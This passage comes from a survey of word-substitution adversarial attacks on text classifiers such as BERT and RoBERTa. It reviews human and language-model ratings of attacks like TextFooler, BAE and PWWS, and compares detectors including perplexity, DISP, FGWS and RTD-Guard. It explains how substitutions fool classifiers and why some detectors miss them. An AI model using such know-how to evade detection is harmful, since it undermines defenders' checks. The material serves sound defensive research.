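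The same study used the grammar checker LanguageTool, not raters, to get the often-repeated figure that 38% of altered texts contain new grammatical errors. LanguageTool found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as wrong verb forms after "to" ("want to knew"), which occurred 123 times in 3,115 altered texts and twice in the originals. LanguageTool missed most of the verb errors that Chiang and Lee planted, so 38% is probably too low.

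Morris and colleagues then used ratings to choose the thresholds for TF-Adj, their stricter version of TextFooler:

1. Raters saw pairs of words without a sentence and said whether replacing the first with the second would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. Morris and colleagues grouped the pairs by cosine similarity, in steps of 0.02, and compared the average ratings. They set the minimum word similarity at 0.90.
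2. With that minimum in place, they generated altered texts at five levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per level. Raters on average agreed that the meaning survived at 0.98, so this became the minimum sentence similarity.

The 0.98 threshold applies to a version of BERT trained to compare sentences, so it isn't directly comparable with the thresholds that other attacks use with the Universal Sentence Encoder.

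With these thresholds, the average rating rose from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB, from 3.37 to 4.18 on MR and from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp. The Yelp rating was still just below the pass mark. Hauser and colleagues object that a threshold based on average ratings also rejects the less similar words that raters would have accepted. Chiang and Lee's similarity tests suggest that no threshold can avoid this problem entirely.

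### Ratings of single swaps

Hauser and colleagues asked people to rate individual substitutions instead of whole texts. For each of four attacks, raters judged 100 word pairs without context and another 100 substitutions in 11-word fragments, with the changed word highlighted. Ten people rated each word pair and five rated each fragment. They used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement that the change preserved the meaning, where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

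| Attack | Mean, words alone | Above 5, words alone | Mean, in context | Above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 22% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 21% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 4% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 0% | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS did about as well as TextFooler when raters saw only the words, but much worse when they saw the context. This fits Chiang and Lee's finding that most of its synonyms belong to the wrong sense of the original word. BAE did worst despite its strict test of sentence similarity.

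Getting people to answer the intended question was difficult. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, perhaps because both words fit the same sentences. Hauser and colleagues added a warning with an example and mixed in test pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch" or "help" and "hindrance". They excluded workers who gave strange answers to these pairs.

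### From one swap to a whole text

Most altered texts contain several substitutions. Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as successful in preserving the meaning only if every substitution had an average rating of at least 5. They called such an attack "valid", although a text that fails this test may still keep its label. If a share *p* of substitutions pass and each passes or fails independently, the chance that a text with *i* substitutions passes is $p^i$. The share of all successful attacks that preserve the meaning is then

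$$P(\text{meaning preserved}) \approx \sum_{i} P(i \text{ substitutions}) \cdot p^{\,i}$$

For TextFooler, *p* is 0.24, so a text with one substitution has a 24% chance of passing. A text with two has a 5.8% chance, and one with three has about a 1.4% chance ($0.24^3$). With nine substitutions, which is typical for AG News, the chance is about three in a million.

Most of the texts that pass must therefore contain only one or two substitutions. Such texts made up 11% of TextFooler's adversarial examples on AG News and 26% on Yelp. Over all lengths, the formula gives a pass rate of about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. The claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks change the meaning is based on these rates.

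The assumption of independence is not quite true, because each substitution affects the next. Hauser and colleagues believe that their estimate therefore makes the attacks look better than they are. Most attacks choose the last substitution for its similarity to the original, which makes it milder than the others, and readers probably become less tolerant as changes accumulate. Texts with a single substitution may also be worse than the formula assumes, because one word can change the label by changing the meaning. For example, TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", and BERT's prediction switched from negative to positive.

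If good substitutions tend to occur together, the estimate is too low instead. Suppose 48% of substitutions pass in half of the texts and none pass in the other half. The average is still 24%, but 5.5% of texts with three substitutions preserve their meaning, four times the earlier estimate. Ratings of isolated substitutions don't measure this clustering. The 24% is also uncertain because it comes from only 100 substitutions. The true share could plausibly be from 17% to 33%, which would put the chance that three independent substitutions all pass between 0.5% and 3.6%.

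The rule that every substitution must pass has a larger effect. If a text with three substitutions were allowed one failure, its chance of passing would rise from 1.4% to 14.5%. Each substitution must also keep the exact meaning, so substituting "lineage" for "blood" fails. The 96% to 99% figure therefore estimates how often attacks change the meaning somewhere in a text, and gives little information about how often they change the correct label.

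### Do readers still give the same label?

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked 378 people to label reviews as positive or negative. They recruited 200 through the paid survey site Prolific and the rest through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels. The reviews were up to 50 words long and came from IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes. Nine attacks had produced altered versions to fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Each participant first labelled five altered and five unaltered reviews in mixed order, never seeing two versions of the same one.

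Participants gave the correct label to 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. The attacks varied widely:

| Attack | Labelled correctly | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| SememePSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
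| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% |

The three attacks that take their replacement words from a masked language model (BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack) are all in the top half of the table, where readers often disagreed with the original label. On BAE's and CLARE's texts, readers matched that label little more often than they would have by guessing, so DistilBERT's new label was often correct. For the last four attacks in the table, the difference in agreement from unaltered reviews was too small to rule out chance.

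An earlier comparison by Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, was less favourable to the attacks. People judged whether each altered text paraphrased the original, read naturally and expressed the same sentiment. All the attacks tended to raise their success rates by changing the sentiment, which Xu, Zhong and colleagues regard as cheating. On one set of Yelp reviews, HotFlip's texts scored well on BLEU, which counts the word sequences two texts share, but raters considered them poor paraphrases. Changing one word in a review leaves nearly all its word sequences intact, even if that word expressed the reviewer's opinion.

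### Suspicion, clarity and grammar

Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study thought that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the unaltered ones. In a similar, earlier test by Morris and colleagues, raters suspected single sentences from MR 57.0% of the time when TextFooler had altered them and 18.6% of the time when it had not. As detectors, human readers thus had a true positive rate of about 60% and a false positive rate of about 20%. TF-Adj's sentences were harder to recognise. Raters correctly classified 58.8% of a mix of these and original sentences, compared with 69.2% for TextFooler's and the 50% expected from guessing.

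Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked participants to mark the changed words. Participants found 45.3% of these words in reviews they had already judged to be altered. In a separate task, participants were told how many words had changed and picked that many, finding 52.4% of the changed words. The attacks had changed about a quarter of the words in these reviews, so random picks would have found about a quarter of the changes. Readers did about twice as well as chance but missed about half of the substitutions.

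A fluent substitution can escape notice even if it reverses the meaning. In an example from *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on language models that review scientific papers, BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery". A reader who knew neither the original text nor the subject would have no reason to object.

Suspicion was closely related to clarity, which participants rated from 1 (not clear) to 4 (very clear). Altered reviews averaged 2.60 and unaltered ones 3.44. Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered reviews they gave the lowest clarity score, but only 25.5% of those they gave the highest, which is close to the rate for unaltered reviews.

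The results on grammar are harder to interpret. When participants saw the two versions together, they reported new errors in 40.6% of the altered reviews, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. For reviews shown alone, Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people noticed errors in 38.9% and suspected reviews with errors less often (44.6%) than reviews without them (73.0%). They conclude that perceived grammar doesn't explain suspicion.

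However, their questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" should mean that it had no errors. If they took "yes" to mean that it had errors, people actually suspected 73.0% of the ungrammatical reviews and 44.6% of the grammatical ones, as one would expect. The same mistake would explain why BERT-Attack appears to have the fewest errors when people see its texts alone but the most when they can compare them with the originals, and why reported errors fall as attacks change more words.

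The overall suspicion rate may be higher than these attacks would normally produce, because Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included many heavily altered reviews, with up to 40% of the words changed, and people were more suspicious of reviews with more changes. The number of changes had no detectable effect on whether people labelled the reviews correctly.

### When people choose the words

If badly designed attacks cause the odd wording, a person who understands the text should be able to avoid it. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. They had Mechanical Turk workers write the 170 altered IMDB reviews whose word frequencies Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin later analysed.

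The workers could replace words but not add or delete them. After each change, they saw how RoBERTa's prediction had moved, and colours showed which words affected it most. They had to make at least 15 attempts per review. With no rules about meaning or grammar, they changed the predicted label in 86% of cases. When they had to preserve both, their success rate fell to 48.8%, and researchers with experience in language processing did even worse.

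Mozes and colleagues then ran four automated attacks on the same 170 reviews. Separate groups of new raters, recruited through Prolific, scored sentiment and naturalness from 1 to 5, with three or four ratings per text. They didn't see the original beside the altered review. The last two columns of the table cover only successful attacks that kept the sentiment.

| Who or what chose the words | Success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | Fall in naturalness | Queries |
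|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 | 10.9 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 0.17 | 140,956 |

People succeeded more often than BAE and the genetic attack, but they changed the sentiment much more often than any of the programs. Multiplying the first two columns suggests that people fooled RoBERTa while keeping the sentiment in about 28% of the reviews, compared with 92% for TextFooler. People needed far fewer queries, although Mozes and colleagues did not count the queries that produced the coloured hints. Workers spent an average of 111 minutes on the four reviews in the main task.

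When people chose the substitute words, the fall in the reviews' naturalness was within the range for the automated attacks, and none of the differences between people and programs was statistically significant. LanguageTool found more errors in the altered review than in the original for 35% of the reviews changed by people, compared with 57% for TextFooler, 92% for BAE and 22% for SememePSO.

People who could choose any word, and were told to preserve meaning and grammar, either failed to fool RoBERTa or often changed the sentiment. This gives some support to the idea that substitution itself forces a choice between keeping the text natural and changing the label. But only about 48 human-altered reviews both fooled RoBERTa and kept their sentiment, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference in naturalness. The workers also tried far fewer substitutions than the programs,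 and a patient writer might do better.

### Why the studies disagree

TextFooler appears in four of these studies, which makes it possible to compare their methods.

| Study | What raters saw | What they judged | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozes and colleagues | Whole altered review | Sentiment | 93% kept it |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Short altered review | Sentiment | 85.9% labelled correctly |
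| Morris and colleagues | Both versions, differences highlighted | Meaning | 3.28 out of 5 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Both versions | Meaning | 2.47 out of 4 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Fragment, changed word highlighted | Meaning | 24% of substitutions above "somewhat agree" |

These results are compatible, because a review can keep its sentiment even when many of the substitutions change a word's meaning. In one example from Mozes and colleagues, a review recommends a film to people who have trouble sleeping and calls it "one of the dullest movies" the reviewer has seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and RoBERTa's classification switched to positive. Raters gave the altered review a sentiment of 1.0, the most negative score, because the rest of it was still a complaint. They also gave it 4.0 for naturalness, compared with 4.5 for the original. A rater who saw only the highlighted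 words "dullest" and "neatest" would surely say that the meaning had changed.

A text's length matters for the same reason. In a long review, other sentences can make up for a bad substitution, but a single sentence may have only one word that expresses an opinion. Mozes and colleagues used IMDB reviews in which TextFooler had changed about 8% of the words, while Dyrmishi and colleagues used shorter texts with more changes. These differences may explain some of the gap between 93% and 85.9%.

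The wording of the question also affects the answers. Morris and colleagues warn against using a ready-made Mechanical Turk questionnaire that asks how similar two sentences are. Two sentences that differ by one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning, so the question favours substitution attacks. Hauser and colleagues add that raters who have to compare two long documents will not bother to look for the differences, and they recommend highlighting the changed passages. But highlighting draws attention to words that an ordinary reader might pass over, so it is better for testing whether a synonym is accurate than whether readers would notice it.

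Ratings of altered text mean little without ratings of unaltered text for comparison. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study mislabelled 28.1% of altered reviews and 11.2% of unaltered ones, so only about 17 percentage points can be due to the attacks. Mozes and colleagues found that naturalness ratings for unaltered IMDB reviews varied widely because the reviews are so informal. LanguageTool found an average of 10.8 errors per review in this unaltered text.

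Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, also asked workers to score the similarity of two identical texts. They believe workers found it harder to recognise identical texts for IMDB reviews than for AG News stories because the reviews are longer. A similarity score below the maximum may therefore reflect inattention as much as a change in meaning. People's accuracy in labelling IMDB reviews was only 2% lower on the versions altered by the paper's attack than on the originals, which again shows that a long review can keep its label after its words are changed.

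### Language models as raters

Large human studies are expensive, so many newer papers use language models as raters. *Q-FAKER* (2025) cites the view that these models can be more reliable than human raters, but it also includes ratings from four human evaluators.

In *LBA* (2026), GPT-4o rated texts from attacks that can observe only BERT's predicted label. It gave the original label to 61% to 66% of the altered MR sentences, depending on the attack, and rated 28% to 38% as fluent. It also rated altered AG News stories from three of the attacks, giving the original label to 76% to 82% but rating only 10% to 14% as fluent. This fits the human results, in that a story can keep its topic even if many of its words are wrong.

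GPT-4o is also a classifier, so the substitutions may fool it when it is used to check the label. If its label changes, the sentiment may really have changed, or GPT-4o may have made the same mistake as BERT. It labelled 91.5% of the unaltered MR sentences correctly, but this doesn't show how accurate it is on texts that an attack has selected because they mislead another classifier.

The best available check on judgements of meaning comes from *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which concerns attacks that make language models invent facts. Two people and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, used the same instructions to judge whether altered texts were equivalent to the originals in 150 examples. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa,

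$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The value is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The model's kappa was 0.680 with one person and 0.639 with the other, while the two people had a kappa of 0.634 with each other. The model therefore agreed with each person about as well as they agreed between themselves. If two raters each call half of the texts equivalent, a kappa of 0.65 means that they agree on about 83% of them, so neither people nor the model provide a precise standard.

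Related evidence comes from attacks on programs that analyse computer code. These attacks rename variables instead of replacing words. In *Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025), GPT-4's naturalness scores agreed with those of experienced programmers to a statistically significant degree for every combination of attacks tested. However, this only rules out chance agreement, and code has different conventions from ordinary prose.

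A language model can also be too strict. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a test on 529 edits that were meant to change what a review said about food or service. According to human labels, 89 of them failed. Two language models then checked each edit, and both had to accept it. They rejected 84% of the failed edits but also half of the correct ones. They accepted about 220 correct edits and 14 failed ones, so 94% of the accepted edits were correct, compared with 83% before the check. The models rejected some of the correct edits because of their fluency or another change in meaning, which the human labels didn't cover.

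The two judges accepted garbled text in at most 10% of cases. Changes in the strength of an opinion were harder to detect. One judge, gpt-oss-120b, accepted 58% to 68% of these when used alone, but requiring both judges to accept reduced the share to at most 18%. Word substitution can cause such changes. For example, replacing "contrived" with "engineered" weakens a criticism without reversing it. The judges were also somewhat inconsistent, rejecting 6% to 14% of the edits they had already accepted when they saw them again in a new order.

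## Detection experiments that look for odd words

People suspected about 60% of the altered reviews they read, but also about 20% of the unaltered ones. A detector is a program meant to do better, so that a defender can discard a suspicious text or send it to a person. Some detectors use only the wording of the text. Others use odd wording only to find suspicious words, then check whether the victim classifier predicts a different label without them.

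### How researchers test a detector

A test needs both altered and clean texts, and earlier studies combined them in different ways. In 2022 Yoo and colleagues published a shared benchmark. They ran TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-Adj against four classifiers: BERT, RoBERTa, a convolutional network and a recurrent network. The texts came from IMDB (a median of 161 words), Yelp (152), AG News (44) and SST-2, the two-label version of SST (16). They generated the altered texts in advance because some attacks are slow. TF-Adj needed up to 44 hours for 5,000 IMDB reviews. On SST-2, TF-Adj produced only about 80 adversarial examples from 1,700 sentences, too few for a test.

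The benchmark provides two ways to build a test set. In the first, the adversarial and clean texts come from separate groups of originals, and the experimenter can choose how many of each to include. In the second, they come from the same group, so each adversarial example appears alongside its original. The attack's success rate then determines the proportions, so a weak attack leaves few adversarial examples among many clean texts. Both methods exclude failed attacks.

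Most detectors give each text a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. AUC summarises all possible thresholds. It is the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random clean text. The other two measures depend on one threshold, which Yoo and colleagues set so that the detector wrongly flags 10% of clean texts. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial examples it catches at that setting. (Their paper's wording describes precision, but its numbers fit the usual definition.) The F1 score combines the true positive rate, *R*, with precision, *P*, which is the share of flagged texts that are really adversarial:

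$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision, and therefore F1, depends heavily on how common attacks are. Suppose a detector catches 85% of adversarial examples and wrongly flags 10% of clean texts. If 500 of 1,000 texts are adversarial, it flags 425 of them and 50 clean ones, and F1 is 0.87. If only 20 are adversarial, the same detector flags 17 of them and 98 clean ones, and F1 falls to 0.25.

In the benchmark, one detector's F1 on TF-Adj's IMDB reviews also fell, from 0.81 when clean and adversarial reviews were about equally common to 0.60 when there were about nine clean reviews for each adversarial one. Its AUC barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.77. AUC is therefore better for comparing detectors, but it doesn't show how many honest writers' reviews a detector would flag.

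### Perplexity of the whole text

The simplest detector flags a text if its perplexity under GPT-2 is too high. It doesn't use the victim classifier, so its performance shows how well odd language alone can reveal an attack. The table gives the AUC that Yoo and colleagues measured with separate groups of originals. The first figure in each cell is for attacks on BERT and the second is for attacks on RoBERTa.

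| Dataset | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-Adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.91, 0.92 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.73, 0.74 |
| IMDB | 0.77, 0.78 | 0.72, 0.76 | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.68, 0.69 |
| Yelp | 0.77, 0.73 | 0.74, 0.72 | 0.65, 0.61 | 0.63, 0.59 |
| SST-2 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.73, 0.74 | 0.67, 0.65 | – |

Perplexity is a fairly good way to detect AG News stories altered by TextFooler or PWWS. At a 10% false positive rate, it caught 76% of TextFooler's adversarial examples against BERT. TextFooler replaces nearly a quarter of the words in a typical AG News story, which is enough to raise the perplexity of the whole text. Professional news writing is probably also more uniform than reviews, whose perplexity varies widely even without an attack, so an altered story stands out more.

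BAE and TF-Adj are much harder to catch this way. BAE's replacements come from BERT, so another language model is also likely to assign them a high probability. TF-Adj applies stricter tests of meaning and grammar than TextFooler. On Yelp reviews that TF-Adj had altered to fool RoBERTa, perplexity caught 12.7% of the adversarial examples, compared with the 10% that flagging texts at random would have caught.

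Perplexity did poorly on misspellings too. When Yoo and colleagues tried it on a character-level attack, its AUC was 0.71 on AG News but only 0.55 on IMDB reviews altered to fool BERT. As with Charmer's edits, a few misspellings hardly change the average for a long text. Yoo and colleagues concluded that perplexity separates altered text from original text on average, but not well enough to serve as a detector.

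### DISP, a trained search for altered words

A detector that scores each word separately avoids this averaging. *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) presented one called DISP, which also tries to repair the text. DISP has two parts, both built on BERT.

The first part, the discriminator, labels each token as altered or original. BERT turns the token into a list of 768 numbers that reflects the words around it, and a linear classifier uses this list to choose the label. The discriminator is trained on texts that the defender has altered, so the correct label for each token is known.

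The second part, the estimator, repairs the tokens that the discriminator flags. It masks each flagged token and uses the two tokens on either side to predict an embedding for the missing word. It then inserts the word whose embedding is closest to the prediction. Any word with a similar meaning to the original should restore the classifier's original label, so the estimator doesn't have to recover the exact word. The victim classifier then labels the repaired text.

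Zhou and colleagues tested five kinds of alteration. They made 50 altered versions of each film review and, if any changed BERT's label, used one of those. For example, in "Old-form moviemaking at its best", swapping two letters gives "at its bets", replacing "best" with a random word gives "at its aggrandize", and replacing it with a neighbour in an embedding space gives "at its way". The table shows the discriminator's precision, which is the share of flagged tokens that were altered, and its recall, which is the share of altered tokens that it flagged.

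| Alteration | Precision, SST-2 | Recall, SST-2 | Precision, IMDB | Recall, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter inserted | 97% | 89% | 92% | 51% |
| Letter deleted | 91% | 88% | 82% | 49% |
| Letters swapped | 96% | 87% | 89% | 50% |
| Random word | 84% | 65% | 52% | 39% |
| Embedding neighbour | 48% | 55% | 20% | 21% |

Misspellings are easy to find, random words are harder, and embedding neighbours, which TextFooler and the genetic attack use, are the hardest. A spell-checker found 94% of the inserted letters on SST-2, but about half of the words it corrected there, and more than 95% on IMDB, had not been changed by the attack.

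Replacing words with embedding neighbours cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 94.3% to 86.2%. DISP brought it back to 93.5%, even though its discriminator found only about a fifth of the altered tokens and four-fifths of the tokens it flagged were original. One possible reason is that the altered reviews lay so close to the classifier's decision boundary that almost any further change could move them back across it. If so, the classifier's response to a change is informative even when the detector can't pinpoint the altered word.

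On SST-2, DISP raised accuracy after a neighbour swap from 65.6% to 77.8%. Putting the true original words back in the flagged places raised it only to 79.2%, so the main difficulty was finding the altered words. DISP's estimator can still fail badly when the context gives no clue to the original word. In "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", it replaced the misspelling with "that", and the classifier labelled the review positive. In "a painfulily funtny ode to gbad behavior", it replaced "funtny" with "silly" and "gbad" with "one", and BERT labelled a positive review negative.

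A discriminator trained on IMDB protected a classifier on SST-2 almost as well as one trained on SST-2. Across all five alterations, accuracy was 80.1% with the IMDB discriminator and 80.8% with the SST-2 one. A defender may therefore not need the classifier's own training data. But both datasets contain film reviews, and the discriminator still needs training examples of the kinds of alteration it should detect.

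Zhou and colleagues also tried DISP on a task in which the classifier decides whether a sentence is acceptable English. The alterations cut BERT's accuracy from 85% to 12%, and DISP raised it to 55%. We can learn little about adversarial examples from this result, because altered text such as "at its aggrandize" often is unacceptable English, so BERT's new label may have been correct.

### FGWS: rare words out, common words in

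Mozes and colleagues turned their finding that substituted words tend to be rare into a detector called FGWS, short for "frequency-guided word substitutions". It needs no training on altered texts. Let $\phi(x)$ be the logarithm of the number of times the word $x$ occurs in the classifier's training data. FGWS first selects the words in the text $X$ whose frequency is below a threshold $\delta$:

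$$X_E = \{x \in X : \phi(x) < \delta\}$$

For each of these words, it collects a set of related words, $S(x)$. The set contains the word's WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, six for IMDB and eight for SST-2. FGWS picks the most frequent of them,

$$x' = \underset{w \in S(x)}{\arg\max} \ \phi(w)$$

and makes the replacement if $x'$ is more common than $x$. This produces a new text, $X'$. Finally, it submits both texts to the victim classifier. If $y$ is the label that the classifier gave to $X$, and $f(X)_y$ is the probability it gave to that label, FGWS flags the text when

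$$f(X)_y - f(X')_y > \gamma$$

The left-hand side is the confidence shift. Mozes and colleagues chose the threshold $\gamma$ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of clean texts in a validation set. They chose $\delta$ by testing FGWS on a simple attack that replaces random words with their most damaging synonyms.

In the altered review of the romantic comedy, "impertinent odoriferous" replaced "smart sweet", and RoBERTa labelled the sentence negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS replaced "impertinent" with "smart" and "odoriferous" with "sweet". This restored the original text, which RoBERTa labelled positive with 99.9% confidence. The probability of "negative" fell from 0.563 to 0.001, a confidence shift of 0.562. Given the same altered text, DISP replaced "impertinent" with "little", kept "odoriferous", and changed "a", which the attack had not altered, to "the". RoBERTa still labelled the result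 positive, with 79.3% confidence.

FGWS can work without finding the original word. The genetic attack changed "first good then bothersome" to "first good then galling", and RoBERTa's label changed from negative to positive with 88.7% confidence. FGWS replaced "galling" with the more common "annoying", and RoBERTa classified the text as negative with 91.3% confidence. "Galling" was a correct synonym that kept the sentence's meaning, but it is a rare word and RoBERTa misclassified the sentence containing it.

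Mozes and colleagues compared FGWS with DISP on attacks against RoBERTa. Both detectors had false positive rates close to 9% on IMDB and 12% on SST-2, so their true positive rates can be compared. The last two columns give RoBERTa's accuracy on the attacked texts after each method had changed them.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Caught by DISP | Caught by FGWS | Accuracy after DISP | Accuracy after FGWS |
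|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic, IMDB | 47.7% | 70.4% | 81.5% | 74.1% | 80.6% |
| PWWS, IMDB | 41.0% | 66.2% | 76.4% | 68.7% | 75.4% |
| Genetic, SST-2 | 40.8% | 57.2% | 57.0% | 60.1% | 61.7% |
| PWWS, SST-2 | 57.4% | 59.6% | 65.6% | 71.0% | 78.2% |

A frequency list thus usually outperformed DISP's two trained BERT models and otherwise roughly matched them, though DISP can also find misspellings. To test whether frequency helps, Mozes and colleagues ran a cruder method that replaces only words missing from the classifier's vocabulary, each with a randomly chosen related word. Its F1 was 0.45, compared with 0.84 for FGWS, on IMDB reviews that PWWS had altered to fool a convolutional network. Many of the harmful words had occurred in the training data, but too rarely for the network to learn how to use them.

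FGWS misses some substitutions because it only replaces rare words. In a film review, the genetic attack changed "the same old killings" to "the same ancient killings", which turned RoBERTa's label from negative to positive. "Ancient" had occurred about 160 times in the training data, so it didn't count as rare. FGWS changed nothing in the review, and the confidence shift was zero. In another review, PWWS changed "magic" to "deception" and "hard to resist" to "laborious to hold". FGWS left all three new words in place and replaced an original word, "unmistakable", with "subtle", which raised RoBERTa's confidence in the wrong label.

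### Why FGWS struggles with BAE

On the shared benchmark, FGWS did best against PWWS, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.94 depending on the dataset and classifier. One likely reason is that both use WordNet, so when PWWS replaces "sweet" with "odoriferous", FGWS can look up "odoriferous" and find "sweet". The AUC was 0.74 to 0.88 against TextFooler, 0.70 to 0.82 against TF-Adj, and only 0.60 to 0.71 against BAE. FGWS got these scores even though Yoo and colleagues tuned its frequency threshold on examples of each attack, an advantage that perplexity didn't have.

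They attribute the weaker results to FGWS's reliance on rare words, since BAE and TF-Adj are subtler attacks. That can't fully explain the BAE results, because BAE's replacements on AG News were even rarer than TextFooler's in Hauser and colleagues' counts. BAE's successes there also depended on words that weren't even loosely similar to the originals. If the new word means something different from the old one, its synonyms will share the new meaning. For example, if an attack replaces "pleasant" with "insipid" in a review, a detector that then replaces "insipid" with "boring" won't shift the classifier's confidence, and the negative label may even be correct.

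The choice of measure also affects how FGWS compares with perplexity. For TextFooler's attacks on BERT with AG News, perplexity had the higher AUC (0.91 compared with 0.84), but FGWS caught more adversarial examples at a 10% false positive rate (82% compared with 76%). FGWS probably gives nearly the same score to many texts that have no rare words or whose rare words can be replaced with little effect on the classifier. It can't rank those texts against each other, which lowers its AUC. A defender limited to a 10% false positive rate would still prefer FGWS here.

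### RTD-Guard: masking the words that look replaced

Frequency lists ignore context, and DISP needs altered texts to learn from. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using ELECTRA, a language model whose ordinary training already resembles the detection of substitutions. In that training, a generator network masks about 15% of the tokens in a sentence and fills the gaps with plausible guesses. A discriminator network then classifies every token as original or replaced. After training on large amounts of text, the discriminator can detect a word that doesn't fit its surroundings, even if the word is common elsewhere.

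RTD-Guard uses the discriminator without further training and works in four steps:

1. The discriminator gives each token a probability of having been replaced.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. It submits the original text, *x*, and the masked text, $x^m$, to the victim classifier. These are its only two queries.
4. It computes the squared confidence shift for the label *c* that the classifier gave to the original text, and flags the text if the result is above 0.09:

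$$S_x = \big(f(x)_c - f(x^m)_c\big)^2 > 0.09$$

Zhu and colleagues chose the threshold using a validation set, and it corresponds to a shift of 0.3 in the probability. Because the shift is squared, a rise in confidence counts as much as an equal fall.

In one example, BERT labelled a news item about an email scam as "Science/Technology" with 97% confidence. An attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and BERT's label became "World" with 54% confidence. The discriminator masked "hoax", "battalion" and part of "leiter", along with "chief" in the headline, which the attack hadn't changed. With these tokens masked, BERT's label returned to "Science/Technology" with 96% confidence. The probability of "World" was then at most 0.04, so it had fallen by at least 0.50. The square of that shift is at least 0.25, well above the threshold.

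RTD-Guard can restore a classifier's original label without masking every substitution. In a story about an Olympic cyclist, an attack made about a dozen changes, such as replacing "medal" with "decorating" and "road cycling" with "routing bicycles". RTD-Guard masked five of the odd words and left those two substitutions in place, but BERT's label still returned from "Science/Technology" to "Sports", with 98% confidence.

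Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on three of the benchmark's datasets, with BERT as the victim model. The table compares its AUC with the AUCs of perplexity and FGWS in the same tests.

| Dataset | Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-Adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Perplexity | 0.886 | 0.869 | 0.663 | 0.659 |
| AG News | FGWS | 0.842 | 0.910 | 0.716 | 0.729 |
| AG News | RTD-Guard | 0.984 | 0.983 | 0.978 | 0.975 |
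| IMDB | Perplexity | 0.751 | 0.695 | 0.650 | 0.685 |
| IMDB | FGWS | 0.873 | 0.908 | 0.709 | 0.784 |
| IMDB | RTD-Guard | 0.983 | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.965 |
| Yelp | Perplexity | 0.768 | 0.748 | 0.665 | 0.627 |
| Yelp | FGWS | 0.876 | 0.910 | 0.703 | 0.823 |
| Yelp | RTD-Guard | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.989 |

At a 10% false positive rate, RTD-Guard caught at least 96% of the adversarial examples in every test. The improvement was greatest on BAE and TF-Adj, the attacks that the other two detectors had largely missed. RTD-Guard was also faster, processing 2,444 AG News texts in 35 seconds, compared with 78 for FGWS and 123 for perplexity. A version with 14 million parameters instead of 335 million was only slightly less accurate, with an AUC of at least 0.951 in every test. In nearly all the tests, RTD-Guard also slightly outperformed RDE, WDR and GradMask, which rely more on the classifier.

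Masking is consistent with the explanation for FGWS's failure on BAE, because a mask removes a wrong word's meaning, which a synonym would preserve. When Zhu and colleagues deleted the suspicious tokens, replaced them with an "unknown" symbol or let ELECTRA's generator fill the gaps, the AUC on AG News stayed between 0.963 and 0.980. All three alternatives also remove the suspicious word without drawing on its synonyms. Zhu and colleagues argue that finding the right tokens matters most.

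### Is it the oddness or the response?

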